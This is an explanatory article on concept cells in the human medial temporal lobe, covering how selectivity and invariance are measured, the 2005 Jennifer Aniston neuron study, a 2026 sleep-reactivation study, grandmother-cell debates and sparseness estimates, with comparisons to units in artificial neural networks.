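# Selective responses in single neurons: concept cells in the human brain and selective units in artificial networks

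## What does it mean for a neuron to respond selectively?

Concept cells are neurons in the human brain that respond to a particular person, place, animal or object across very different pictures of it, and in some cases to its written or spoken name. They lie in the medial temporal lobe (MTL), a region that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need much of this region to form new memories. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues first reported these neurons in 2005, in epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. Researchers have since looked for similar behaviour in the units of artificial neural networks.

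Both fields describe their findings with the word "selective", but a highly selective neuron can respond to a single photograph of a person and not to other pictures of her. A neuron can also be selective for a person without affecting whether the patient recognises her.

### Spikes and activations

A neuron is a cell that signals to other cells with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, but their number and timing vary. Most neurons fire occasionally even when nothing in particular is happening, and the rate at which they do so is called the baseline rate. A response is a change from this baseline, usually an increase, after some event. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes a hippocampal neuron that averaged one spike every two seconds while a patient looked at 12 pictures, 35 times each.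 The trials with a picture of Stonehenge made up a twelfth of the total but contained 45% of the spikes.

A microwire in the brain picks up spikes from several nearby cells at once, so counting one neuron's spikes requires sorting them first. Software groups the spikes by shape into clusters, each attributed to one neuron (a single unit) or to several that the software could not separate (a multi-unit). One wire in the same study detected 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes. A cluster with only 4% of them came from a neuron that responded strongly to a picture of Vladimir Putin, and that response was hard to see in the unsorted spikes.

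Researchers then have to decide how large an increase counts as a response. Rey and colleagues required the median spike count between 200 and 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared to be greater than one and to exceed the baseline mean by more than four standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical size of the random variation). The increase also had to last at least 100 milliseconds and recur across trials. *Learned response dynamics reflect stimulus timing and encode temporal expectation violations*, a study of mouse visual cortex, used a looser threshold of two standard deviations above the neuron's own mean rate. Both rules are reasonable, but they would sometimes classify the same cell differently.

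An artificial unit is a much simpler thing. It is one component of an artificial neural network, a program made of many such components, usually in layers. The unit takes in a list of numbers (the brightness of pixels, say, or the outputs of the layer before), multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function:

$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$

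The $x$ values are the inputs, the $w$ values are the weights and $b$ is the constant. A common choice of $f$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. With inputs 1 and 3, weights 2 and −0.5, and a constant of 0.1, the sum is 2 − 1.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, which is also the unit's activation. Training the network means adjusting the weights until its final outputs are good enough.

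People who compare brains with networks usually treat a unit's activation as a rough counterpart of a neuron's firing rate. But an activation is a single number with no spikes behind it, and a network with no random parts produces the same activation every time it receives the same input. A network also has no resting state to serve as a baseline, so the researcher has to choose a reference level, such as zero or the unit's mean activation over many inputs.

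### Selective relative to what?

Selectivity is the degree to which a neuron or unit responds to some inputs or tasks and not to others, among those tested. Whether a unit counts as selective therefore depends on the unit, the threshold for a response, and the set of inputs. The table below gives invented spike counts for three neurons and eight pictures. Suppose each neuron has a baseline of 1 spike per window with a standard deviation of 0.75, so the four-standard-deviation rule puts the threshold at 4 spikes.

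| Picture | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, facing the camera | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Anna, in profile | 8 | 5 | 9 |
| Anna, in a hat | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Clara | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tower | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Chair | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Pictures above threshold* | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| *Selective, within this set, for* | Anna | faces | one photograph |
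| *Invariant across the pictures of Anna* | yes | yes | no |
| *What its firing alone reveals* | the picture shows Anna | the picture shows a face | it is the profile photograph |
| *Causal role* | unknown | unknown | unknown |

A neuron's apparent selectivity depends on which pictures are in the set. Without the dog, the tower and the chair, Neuron B responds to every remaining picture, so it is not selective. If the set keeps those three but leaves out Ben and Clara, Neuron B responds only to the three pictures of Anna, as Neuron A does. If the profile is the only picture of Anna, we cannot tell Neuron A from Neuron C. Selectivity also depends on the threshold. At two standard deviations (2.5 spikes), Neuron A also responds to Clara, and with a cut-off at 8 spikes, Neuron B responds only to Ben.

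Recordings from real neurons show the same effect. Rolls and Tovee (1995) measured the selectivity of neurons in the temporal visual cortex of monkeys with an index that is lower when a neuron responds to a smaller share of the stimuli. The index averaged 0.33 over all the stimuli and 0.60 over the faces alone, so the same neurons look far less selective when the non-faces are excluded.

In human recordings, the set of pictures is always small compared with everything the patient knows. A typical screening session, as Rey and colleagues describe it, uses about 100 pictures, so any neuron that responds at all responds to at least about 1% of them, and a neuron whose preferred picture is missing looks unresponsive. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,415 units in 17 patients. They found 339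 that responded to at least one picture, and 314 of these responded to exactly one. However, the units were tested with at most a dozen pictures, which the team had picked that morning because they seemed to drive some neuron, so the count is limited evidence of extreme selectivity. The team also notes that any of the unresponsive units might have qualified as selective with the right picture.

How selective neurons appear can also depend on the recording method. *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging* (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021) compared 11,030 neurons recorded with electrodes in mouse visual cortex with 41,578 recorded by calcium imaging, which films a fluorescent signal that follows a cell's activity. The mice saw the same stimuli under closely matched conditions. The two methods agreed on which stimuli the neurons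 preferred, but electrodes showed a larger share of responsive neurons, and imaging showed higher selectivity among the responsive ones. This is partly because a burst of spikes produces a disproportionately large fluorescent signal, while isolated spikes may produce very little, so imaging can miss weaker responses. Lowering the threshold for a fluorescent event narrowed the gap between the methods.

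### Invariance, sparseness, explicitness and causal role

A neuron is invariant if it responds the same way to different presentations of one thing. Neuron C is the most selective cell in the table but is not invariant at all. Neuron B is about as invariant as Neuron A across the pictures of Anna, but it also fires to Ben and Clara. A concept cell must be both selective and invariant, and the two properties need separate tests. For example, *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, a study of the inferior temporal cortex (IT, a late stage of visual processing), scored tolerance to changes in size as $1 - (R_{max} - R_{min})/(R_{max} + R_{min})$, where $R_{max}$ and $R_{min}$ are the neuron's highest and lowest firing rates to one shape across all the sizes. Applied to the three pictures of Anna, the same formula gives about 0.94 for Neuron A, 0.91 for Neuron B and 0 for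 Neuron C.

Invariance also depends on what the experimenter varied. A neuron that responds to Anna in a hat may not respond to the word "Anna". Niediek and colleagues found 314 selective units, but they called only 86 of them concept cells because only those responded to the written name as well as the picture. Other teams require only responses to several different photographs, so counts of concept cells from different papers are not always comparable.

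Sparseness comes in two forms that are easy to confuse. A neuron has lifetime sparseness if only a small fraction of the stimuli, read down its column of the table, drive it. Population sparseness holds when a given stimulus drives only a small fraction of the neurons, read across its row. The profile photograph drives all three neurons here, while Ben's picture drives one. One form does not guarantee the other, and Willmore, Mazer and Gallant (2011), in *Sparse coding in striate and extrastriate visual cortex*, list the assumption that it does among those they set out to examine. If a hundred neurons each respond to only one picture in a thousand, and it is the same picture for all of them, every neuron is lifetime-sparse, yet that picture drives the whole population. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* reports that the two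 measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some ways of coding images. Both measures apply unchanged to artificial units, and *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* computes both for the units of a model of motion vision.

Information is explicit to the extent that an observer could easily read it from a few neurons. Neuron A makes Anna's presence explicit, at least within this set, because an observer who saw only its spikes could say whether she was in the picture. Suppose two other neurons respond, one to Anna and Ben and the other to Anna and Clara. Neither neuron alone identifies Anna, but when both fire, only Anna fits. The information is still there, but an observer has to combine the two responses to read it. Rey and colleagues report that researchers could use real MTL recordings to work out which person a patient was looking at, but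 generally not which picture of that person. These cells make identity easy to read but discard most of the visual detail.

The last row of the table has no information because spike counts show what a neuron responds to, but not whether its firing changes anything downstream. Neuron A might contribute to recognising Anna, or it might fire because other neurons have already recognised her. To find out, a researcher has to silence the cell, or make it fire, and watch for a change in behaviour. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) argues that neurons for single objects would have no such causal power, partly because the literature contains no reported case of a patient who lost the ability to recognise just one very familiar object. The lack of such a case is weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring MTL neurons usually respond to unrelated things, so an injury would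 be unlikely to destroy every cell for one object and spare the cells for all the others.

### Selectivity for a task

So far only the picture has changed. In the standard screening session, the patient's task is always to say whether there was a person in the picture. A neuron that fires to Anna during this task might fall silent if the question were whether the photograph is in colour. It would then be selective for a task, or for a combination of task and picture, which a session with a single task could not reveal. Donoghue, Cao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly shift representations* that most experiments use only one task, so it is unclear how far a neuron's responses carry over to another.

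Some MTL neurons are selective for whether a stimulus is new or familiar, whatever it shows (Kubska and Kamiński, 2021, *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*). Averaging a neuron's responses over all presentations of each picture would hide this selectivity, because the same picture is new the first time and familiar afterwards.

### From gnostic neurons to artificial networks

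Physiologists first observed selectivity as tuning. In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied cells in the visual cortex that respond best to a line at a certain angle, and progressively less as the line turns away from it. They found a hierarchy in which cells at later stages were more selective and also responded to their preferred stimulus at more positions on the retina. They ended their 1965 paper by saying that no one could know how far this kind of analysis could go.

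The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski proposed in a 1967 book that the hierarchy ends in "gnostic" neurons, which respond to whole things such as a face, a hand or a place, and that these neurons sit together in specialised areas of cortex. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the proposal to Hubel and Wiesel's work, to experiments in which damage to the inferior temporal cortex impaired monkeys' visual discrimination, and to patients who lose the ability to recognise certain kinds of things after brain damage. Around 1970, Gross and his colleagues found neurons in monkeys that fired selectively to hands and faces, though most of the face cells responded, more weakly, to many different faces.

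The name "grandmother cell" came from a joke that Jerry Lettvin told students in his perception course at MIT. A fictional neurosurgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, in whatever form she appears. He removes them all from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of a Philip Roth novel. Afterwards, Portnoy remembers the red dress that used to walk around the house, but not who wore it. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells. Gross dates the story to 1967 in his abstract and to about 1969 in his text; the novel came out in 1969, which favours the later date. The joke had thousands of cells for one mother, although the phrase later came to suggest a single neuron. The story also describes a causal test, since the surgeon proves his point by removing the cells.

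In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow published a more careful version in *Single Units and Sensation*, which set out five "dogmas" about how single neurons relate to what a person perceives. One holds that the sensory system represents a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. Barlow proposed small groups of "cardinal" cells, a name he chose because there are more cardinals than popes. He rejected grandmother cells because he thought one cell could not capture everything in a percept.

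The question reached people who build artificial networks because they were having a similar argument. Psychologists had long modelled the mind with networks, and disagreed about whether a single unit should stand for a single thing (localist coding) or whether only a pattern over many units should (distributed coding). In 2009 Jeffrey Bowers cited highly selective neurons as support for localist coding. Plaut and McClelland, in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain*, replied that his view of what a distributed network can look like was too narrow. Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, also replied, and praised Bowers for bringing the modelling and the recordings together. Having a system whose workings can be inspected helps settle what a selective cell implies about the system around it.

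Artificial networks also remove several of the practical obstacles. A researcher can record from every unit, show it a million pictures instead of a hundred, and switch it off and on again to see what changes. Buchan (2019), in *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse*, describes a 2018 example of this "artiphysiology". Pospisil and colleagues tested units in the middle layers of networks trained on natural images. The units responded to the simple abstract shapes that physiologists use much as cells in the brain's higher visual areas do. But some of the images that drove them most strongly were far more complicated, such as the face of a dog.

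## What did Quiroga and colleagues find in the human brain?

### Recording single neurons in patients

Researchers cannot put electrodes into a healthy person's brain just for an experiment, so they work with epilepsy patients who need the electrodes anyway. Drugs fail to control seizures in about a quarter of people with epilepsy. Surgeons can help some of these patients by removing the piece of brain where the seizures begin. When scalp recordings and brain scans do not locate it, surgeons implant up to 12 thin probes called depth electrodes, and the patient stays in hospital for a week or more until enough seizures have occurred. Seizures often begin in the MTL, so surgeons place most of the electrodes there.

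Reddy's *Visual Representations in the Human MTL* describes the equipment at the University of California, Los Angeles, where the neurosurgeon Itzhak Fried operated on the patients of the 2005 study. Each depth electrode was 1.25 millimetres across and had six or seven metal contacts that doctors used to monitor seizures. Nine microwires, each 40 micrometres thick, ran through its hollow core and stuck out 3 to 4 millimetres beyond the tip. Eight picked up spikes and the ninth served as an electrical reference. Most patients had eight electrodes, so the researchers could record from 64 wires. Brain scans showed the tip of the electrode but not the microwires, so the researchers knew which brain structure the wires were in but not their exact position within it.

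Software sorted the spikes on each wire by shape. The equipment measured the voltage 28,000 times a second, and the software marked each time the filtered signal crossed a threshold. For each crossing it saved 64 measurements, covering about 2.3 milliseconds, which was enough to trace the shape of one spike. It converted each shape into 64 coefficients, kept the ten that best distinguished the shapes, and grouped spikes with similar values. The researchers adjusted the result by hand about 20% of the time, merging or splitting clusters. They also decided by eye which clusters were single units. One criterion was that fewer than 1% of a single unit's spikes should come within 3 milliseconds of each other, because a neuron cannot fire again immediately after a spike.

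Because the patients have epilepsy, their neurons might not behave like other people's. According to Rey and colleagues, usually only a few of the implanted sites turn out to be involved in the seizures, which reduces this concern but does not remove it.

### From categories to individuals

The first selective neurons that Fried's group found using varied pictures were less specific than concept cells. Kreiman, Koch and Fried (2000), in *Category-specific visual responses of single neurons in the human medial temporal lobe*, recorded 427 neurons and found that 14% responded selectively to a category, such as faces, houses, famous people or animals. They could predict a picture's category from a single neuron's firing rate with an average error probability of 0.24. Reddy describes one of these cells, in the entorhinal cortex, which responded to every animal picture and to none from the seven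 other categories, which included cars, objects and famous faces.

Kreiman (2002), in *On the neuronal activity in the human brain during visual recognition*, reports some much more selective units, which responded to only one or a few pictures. Like Neuron C in the earlier table, these might have been selective for a photograph rather than for a person. But other units in the group's recordings hinted at selectivity for the subject of the pictures. One responded only to three completely different pictures of Bill Clinton. Others responded only to the Beatles, to cartoons from *The Simpsons*, or to the basketball player Michael Jordan.

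### The 2005 experiment

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) searched systematically for such cells. They recorded from eight patients over 21 sessions, and each search had two stages.

The first was a screening session, usually early in the morning. The patient saw about 94 pictures on average: famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, plus some that the researchers had chosen after talking to the patient. Each picture appeared for one second, six times, in shuffled order. The patient pressed a key to say whether the picture showed a human face, a task meant to keep their attention on the screen.

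The researchers analysed the data straight away, because a unit recorded on a hospital ward in the morning may be gone by the afternoon. They looked for pictures that had driven at least one unit, and in a testing session soon afterwards they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing in them. If too few pictures had driven a unit, they used the ones with the strongest responses. They tried to make the pictures of each person as different as possible by varying clothing, size and viewpoint. A testing session contained on average about 89 pictures, covering about 14 people or things, and 18 of the 21 sessions also included written names.

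The team counted a unit's spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared and took the median over six presentations. They treated the unit as responding to the picture if this median was at least two spikes and more than five standard deviations above the unit's mean baseline count. With the median, a burst on only one or two of the six trials was not enough. The two-spike minimum mattered for nearly silent cells. For the unit that later became famous for its responses to Jennifer Aniston, five standard deviations above baseline was only 0.82 spikes, so a median of one spike would otherwise have been enough.

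The team recorded 993 units, made up of 343 single units and 650 multi-units. Only 132, about 13%, responded to any picture. These units were highly selective, each responding on average to 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three out of 89, though this ranged from 0.9% to 22.8% across units.

### Testing for invariance

The researchers then tested whether the pictures that a unit responded to showed the same person. For a unit that had responded to a picture of Halle Berry, for example, they took the median spike count for each picture and gradually lowered a cut-off from the highest count. At each level, they calculated the share of Berry pictures with counts above the cut-off (the hit rate) and the share of all other pictures with counts above it (the false-positive rate). Plotting the hit rate against the false-positive rate gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

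The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that the unit responds more to a randomly chosen picture of Berry than to a randomly chosen picture of something else, with ties counting half. A unit with no preference for her scores about 0.5, and a unit that responds more to every picture of her than to any other picture scores 1. For the invented neurons in the earlier table, the AUC for Anna is 1.00 for Neuron A, 0.77 for Neuron B and 0.63 for Neuron C.

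A high score can also occur by chance, especially with few pictures. The researchers therefore drew 99 random sets of pictures for each unit, each the same size as the person's set, and calculated each set's AUC. They called the unit invariant only if the person's set scored higher than all 99. If the person's pictures were no different from a random selection, their set would score highest about one time in 100.

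A cell that fires to only one photograph would almost certainly fail this test. The session with the Aniston unit used 87 pictures, seven of which showed her alone. If the unit had responded to only one of those seven, about eight of the 99 random sets would have contained that photograph and scored just as high.

The test slightly favours the person's set, because the researchers ran it only for people with at least one picture that had already produced a response. If one of seven pictures produced the strongest response and the other six produced no stronger responses than pictures outside the set, the AUC would be only about 0.57.

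Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the test. One or two would have passed by chance if the test had been run once per unit on meaningless data. The AUCs of the 51 units ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94. Some of these units were imperfectly selective. At the bottom of the range, a picture of something else draws a stronger response than a picture of the right person about one time in four. The team got similar totals from two other analyses, with 55 units passing when it used single trials instead of medians and 49 when it used an analysis of variance.

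Of the 51 units, 38 were invariant for a person, six for a landmark, five for an animal and two for a kind of food. Eight of the 51 responded to two different individuals, or to an individual and an object. Six of those eight were multi-units, so the two responses could have come from different neurons.

The team also found eight units, or 6.1% of the responsive units, that responded to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name. Six of the eight were in the hippocampus. Such responses were much rarer than invariance across photographs, but they are much stronger evidence of an abstract response, because a written name looks nothing like a face.

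### The Aniston, Berry and Opera House units

The most famous unit came from the left posterior hippocampus of one patient. It responded to all seven pictures showing Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures in the session, with an AUC of 1.00. Its baseline was about one spike every 35 seconds, while a picture of her produced 4.85 spikes on average within 300 milliseconds.

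The other 80 pictures included some of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, and the unit did not respond to those. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted them among the "other" pictures in the ROC test. If they had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the AUC would have been lower. The perfect score therefore means that the unit separated pictures of Aniston alone from all the others, not that it detected her wherever she appeared.

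In another patient, a unit in the right anterior hippocampus responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a role she had played, but not to pictures of Catwoman that did not show Berry. The costume therefore cannot explain the response, and photographs, a line drawing and a string of letters share no simple visual feature. The unit's AUC was 0.99.

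In the third example, a multi-unit in the left anterior hippocampus responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Sydney Opera House, so the team treated them as one landmark in the ROC test, which gave an AUC of 0.97. The unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower". Its responses matched what the patient thought the building was. However, two buildings that a person confuses probably look alike, which could also explain why the unit responded to both. And because this was a multi-unit, one neuron may have responded to the pictures and another to the words.

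Quian Quiroga and colleagues concluded that these cells form a sparse, explicit and invariant code, although they did not claim that each cell represents only one thing. They suggested that the code helps turn what a person sees into long-term memories.

### Why the responses come so late

Most responses began about 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared. About a third of the responsive cells stopped firing when the picture disappeared, about a third fired a short burst of about six spikes, and the rest kept firing for up to a second after the picture had gone. The key press could not have caused these responses, because patients did not press a key until at least a second after the picture appeared.

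A delay of 300 milliseconds is slow for the visual system. Rey and colleagues note that neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys respond after about 100 milliseconds and comparable areas in humans are similarly fast. These areas send connections directly to the MTL, so a signal could reach it well before the concept cells begin to fire. Rey and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to process the stimulus further, perhaps combining information from several senses.

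The delay also fits with the effects of brain damage. People who have lost parts of the MTL on both sides have trouble with new memories but generally still perceive pictures normally. If concept cells were responsible for the initial recognition of faces, these patients would probably have more trouble with faces than they do. Both findings make it more likely that the cells take part in remembering whom a person has seen, though neither shows that any particular cell is necessary for this.

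### Spoken names and new acquaintances

In 2009 Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested whether the neurons would also respond when patients heard a name instead of seeing a picture or written name. For each person or object, they showed patients three pictures and the written name, and played the name in a computer-generated voice.

*An extension of the localist representation theory*, which quotes the 2009 paper, gives two of the clearest examples. A neuron in the left anterior hippocampus responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also responded, more weakly, to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in another patient's entorhinal cortex responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but not to any other picture, text or sound.

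The researchers also used themselves as stimuli. The science writer Carl Zimmer reported in July 2009 that some neurons responded strongly to only one of the researchers, including to that researcher's name, although the seven patients had met the researchers only a day or two earlier. Such responses therefore do not require years of exposure to a person. The finding does not show how the neurons became selective, because nobody had recorded them before the patients met the researchers.

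Researchers have since extended the result to smell. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, the smell of banana and the written word "banana". Another neuron, in a region of cortex that processes smells, responded to liquorice in all three forms. It also responded to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets.

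At first people called these cells "Jennifer Aniston neurons". In a 2012 review, Quian Quiroga used the newer name "concept cells" and argued that they are building blocks of declarative memory, which is memory for facts and events that a person can consciously recall. The new name is more general, but it also implies that the cells represent concepts. A neuron passes the 2005 test by responding to several pictures of one person, which does not establish that it represents a concept.

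### Counting concept cells again in 2026

In a study published in November 2026, Niediek and colleagues looked for evidence that concept cells help store memories during sleep. Their design and counts are quite different from those of the 2005 study.

On the first morning, each patient saw 100 to 150 pictures. The researchers picked up to 12 that seemed to drive a unit and wrote a short illustrated story around them. In the evening, before the patient had seen the story, they showed these pictures again, along with their written names. The patient then memorised the story and recalled it six times. The recording continued overnight, and the patient recalled the story once more the next morning. Patients remembered the story well, getting 98.7% of the items right in the last evening recall and 93.9% in the morning.

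The table compares the counts from the two studies.

| | Quian Quiroga and colleagues | Niediek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures used for the counts | about 89, including several views of each person or thing | at most 12, chosen that morning |
| What a response had to exceed | activity before the picture | activity for the other pictures, with a further check against activity before the picture |
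| Units recorded | 993 | 1,415 |
| Units that responded | 132 | 339 |
| Units that passed the next test | 51 (invariant across different views) | 314 (responded to exactly one picture) |
| Units that responded to a picture and its written name | 8 | 86 |

A larger share of units responded in 2026 (24%) than in 2005 (13%), but this does not show that concept cells are more common than the 2005 study suggested. One reason is the choice of pictures. Both teams chose pictures that had drawn responses in a screening session, but in 2026 these made up almost the entire final set. For comparison, *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* used a fixed set of 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories, and found responses in 785 of 4,917 units (16%).

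The two studies also define a response differently. Niediek and colleagues calculated a selectivity index for each picture:

$SI_i = \dfrac{N_i - m_i}{s_i}$

Here $N_i$ is the unit's average spike count for picture $i$, while $m_i$ and $s_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of its average counts for all the other pictures. They combined this index with a statistical comparison against the baseline. The higher the index, the weaker the statistical evidence they required, and with an index of 5 or more they required hardly any. A unit that responded strongly and equally to every picture would have an index near zero, so it would not count as responsive, although it would have under the 2005 rule. The 2026 definition therefore builds in some of the selectivity that the study then reports.

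The test for a concept cell also changed, from several views of a person to one picture and its name, and a unit could pass either test and fail the other. The 2026 rule for names was also fairly generous, because an index of 3 was enough and a response in either the evening or the morning counted. But four sessions included no written names, so the team could not have found concept cells in them.

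Units that responded to a name made up 6.1% of responsive units in 2005 and 6.1% of all recorded units in 2026. These matching percentages can mislead because their denominators differ. As a share of responsive units, the 2026 figure is 25%.

Comparing brain regions within the 2026 study is safer, because it uses the same rules throughout. Among the units that responded to exactly one picture, the share that also responded to its name was 43% in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex.

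### What the cells did during sleep

Before the patients slept, the team checked whether the cells took part in recall. In the hippocampus and amygdala, concept cells fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared, while the patient was trying to remember what came next, than while the patient was recalling other items. The cells were therefore responding to a remembered item that was not in view. Niediek and colleagues found no such effect in the parahippocampal cortex.

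The hippocampal concept cells were about as active in slow-wave sleep as when the patient was awake. Many researchers associate this deep stage of sleep with storing memories. The cells fired less in REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. They fired more during ripples, which are very brief, fast oscillations in the hippocampus that seem to be important in rodents for storing memories of places. However, neurons that had not responded to any picture also fired more during ripples, so the increase is not specific to concept cells.

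The better evidence for reactivation comes from pairs of cells. The researchers divided the night into quarter-second intervals and measured how closely two cells' spike counts rose and fell together. During slow-wave sleep, the average correlation was 0.039 for pairs of hippocampal concept cells and 0.018 for pairs of unresponsive neurons with similar firing rates. The difference was larger during ripples in slow-wave sleep, when the averages were 0.182 and 0.040. Niediek and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cells whose concepts had appeared in the same story were reactivated together, which could strengthen the connections between them.

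This interpretation is uncertain because the result depends on only 13 or 14 pairs of concept cells. The study had no concept cells for people or things outside the story to compare them with, so concept cells might fire together more than other neurons do, whatever the patient has learned.

The second is that the correlations may have existed before the patient learned the story. The team tested this with the larger group of hippocampal units that responded to one picture, whether or not they responded to its name. They split the pairs into those with higher and lower correlations during recall. The two halves also differed during slow-wave sleep, but not significantly in the period before learning, which suggests that the story had an effect. However, a pair's correlation during recall predicted its correlation before learning about as well as it predicted its correlation during slow-wave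 sleep (0.22 and 0.20). Only the slow-wave sleep result was statistically significant, probably because the team had about half as many pairs for the earlier period. The study therefore gives good evidence that these cells fire together during sleep, but weaker evidence that learning the story made them do so.

The team also asked whether the cells fired in the order of the story. In rats, place cells, which fire when the animal is in a particular location, later fire again in the order the animal visited those locations. Many pairs of human cells had a preferred order, usually firing less than 25 milliseconds apart, but that order did not match the story's. During slow-wave sleep, 11 of the 28 hippocampal pairs with a clear preferred order fired in story order, which is no better than chance.

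Niediek and colleagues think the difference comes from when the cells acquire their preferences. A rat's brain can assign place cells to a new route in the order in which they already tend to fire. The human cells responded to their preferred pictures before the patient had seen the story, so the brain could not assign them to new concepts to match the story's order. This explanation is plausible, but with 28 pairs, the study could easily have missed anything weaker than a fairly strong tendency to fire in story order.

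## Does one neuron stand for one concept?

### Versions of the grandmother-cell hypothesis

A cell that fires to seven pictures of Jennifer Aniston and to none of 80 others looks like a grandmother cell, a hypothetical neuron that represents only one thing. Whether it counts as one depends on the version of the hypothesis, and people who argue about grandmother cells often mean different versions.

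The strongest version of this idea is that neurons and concepts correspond one to one. The recordings make this very unlikely. The human MTL has about a billion neurons, so if only one of them represented Aniston, a session that picks up about 47 units would have roughly a 1 in 20 million chance of including it. Quanta Magazine's *Concept cells help your brain abstract information and build memories* (2025) reports that Quian Quiroga never concluded from his discovery that a concept has only one neuron.

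In a weaker version, each concept has many duplicate neurons, as in Lettvin's joke about the 18,000 mother cells, but each neuron still represents only one thing. If a billion neurons were divided equally among 20,000 familiar things, each thing would have 50,000 neurons, and losing a few would do little harm.

In the weakest of these versions, a neuron may respond to several things, as long as it responds most to one of them. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures, sparseness indices, and complementary-learning systems*, calls a model of face recognition localist if every familiar face has at least one unit that responds maximally to it, and if this response signals that face. The unit may also respond less strongly to similar faces. Jeffrey Bowers, the psychologist whose 2009 paper revived the debate, holds a similar view. In *The persistent and unreasonable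 confusion regarding grandmother cells*, he adds that the brain identifies the thing when the neuron's firing passes a threshold, and that the hypothesis covers only familiar things.

### Why the 2005 team did not claim unique coding

Quian Quiroga's team gave three reasons for not claiming that a neuron codes for one thing only. One was that some of their units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Even the Aniston unit may have been less exclusive than it looked. According to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the researchers repeated the experiment the next day with many more pictures related to her, and the neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. (By then, the wire may have been picking up a different neuron.)

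They also pointed out that a session of about 30 minutes covers only a tiny part of what a patient knows, so a neuron might respond to many things that the researchers never showed.

Their third reason was that effective pictures were too easy to find. Suppose a patient knows 20,000 things and a neuron responds to exactly one of them. A screening session with pictures of 94 different things would have a 94/20,000, or about 0.5%, chance of including the right one. With 47 such neurons, the researchers would find a response in only about one session in five. Having several neurons respond to the same thing does not change this, provided that neurons are divided evenly among the things, because each neuron still responds to only one.

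The screening sessions are a fairer test of this prediction than the testing sessions. The response rate in the testing sessions can't be used to check it, because the researchers had chosen most of those pictures for having already evoked responses. In the screening sessions, Quian Quiroga and colleagues report, the responsive units responded to 3.1% of the pictures on average, or about three out of 94. A grandmother cell would respond to one, or to a few if the set included several pictures of the same thing.

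### Estimating how many things drive a neuron

In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) used this argument to estimate the lifetime sparseness of a typical MTL neuron, defined here as the fraction $a$ of all the things a patient knows that would activate it. A lower value means a sparser code. If a patient knows 20,000 things, a grandmother cell would respond to one of them, so $a$ would be 1/20,000, or 0.005%. In a fully distributed code, each neuron would respond to half of them, so $a$ would be 50%.

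Their method uses Bayes' rule, which describes how to update the probability of a hypothesis in light of new data. Before looking at the recordings, they treated every value of $a$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If a neuron then responds to $r$ out of $S$ pictures, the probability density for $a$ becomes

$f(a) = (S+1)\dbinom{S}{r}\,a^{r}(1-a)^{S-r}$

If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1%. If it responds to none, the curve peaks at zero, but the curve's mean is still about 1%, because 100 pictures are too few to rule out that the neuron responds to one thing in 100.

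One neuron is therefore weak evidence, so the team analysed all the units in a session together. For each session, they counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that triggered a response in at least one unit. They calculated the probability of these counts at each value of $a$ and applied Bayes' rule again. Then they averaged the resulting curves from 34 sessions, which covered 1,425 units in 11 patients. The calculation assumes that a unit either responds or does not, that units respond independently of one another, and that all units have the same sparseness.

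When a response had to exceed the baseline by five standard deviations, the averaged curve peaked at 0.23% and had a mean of 0.54%. With a threshold of three standard deviations, it peaked at 0.70% and had a mean of 1.2%. Waydo and colleagues concluded that $a$ most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%.

A rough count gives a similar answer. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or 3,696 unit-picture pairs. About 16.4 pictures triggered a response in at least one unit, and about 3.6 of those did so in at least two, so there were at least 20 responses, or 0.54% of the pairs.

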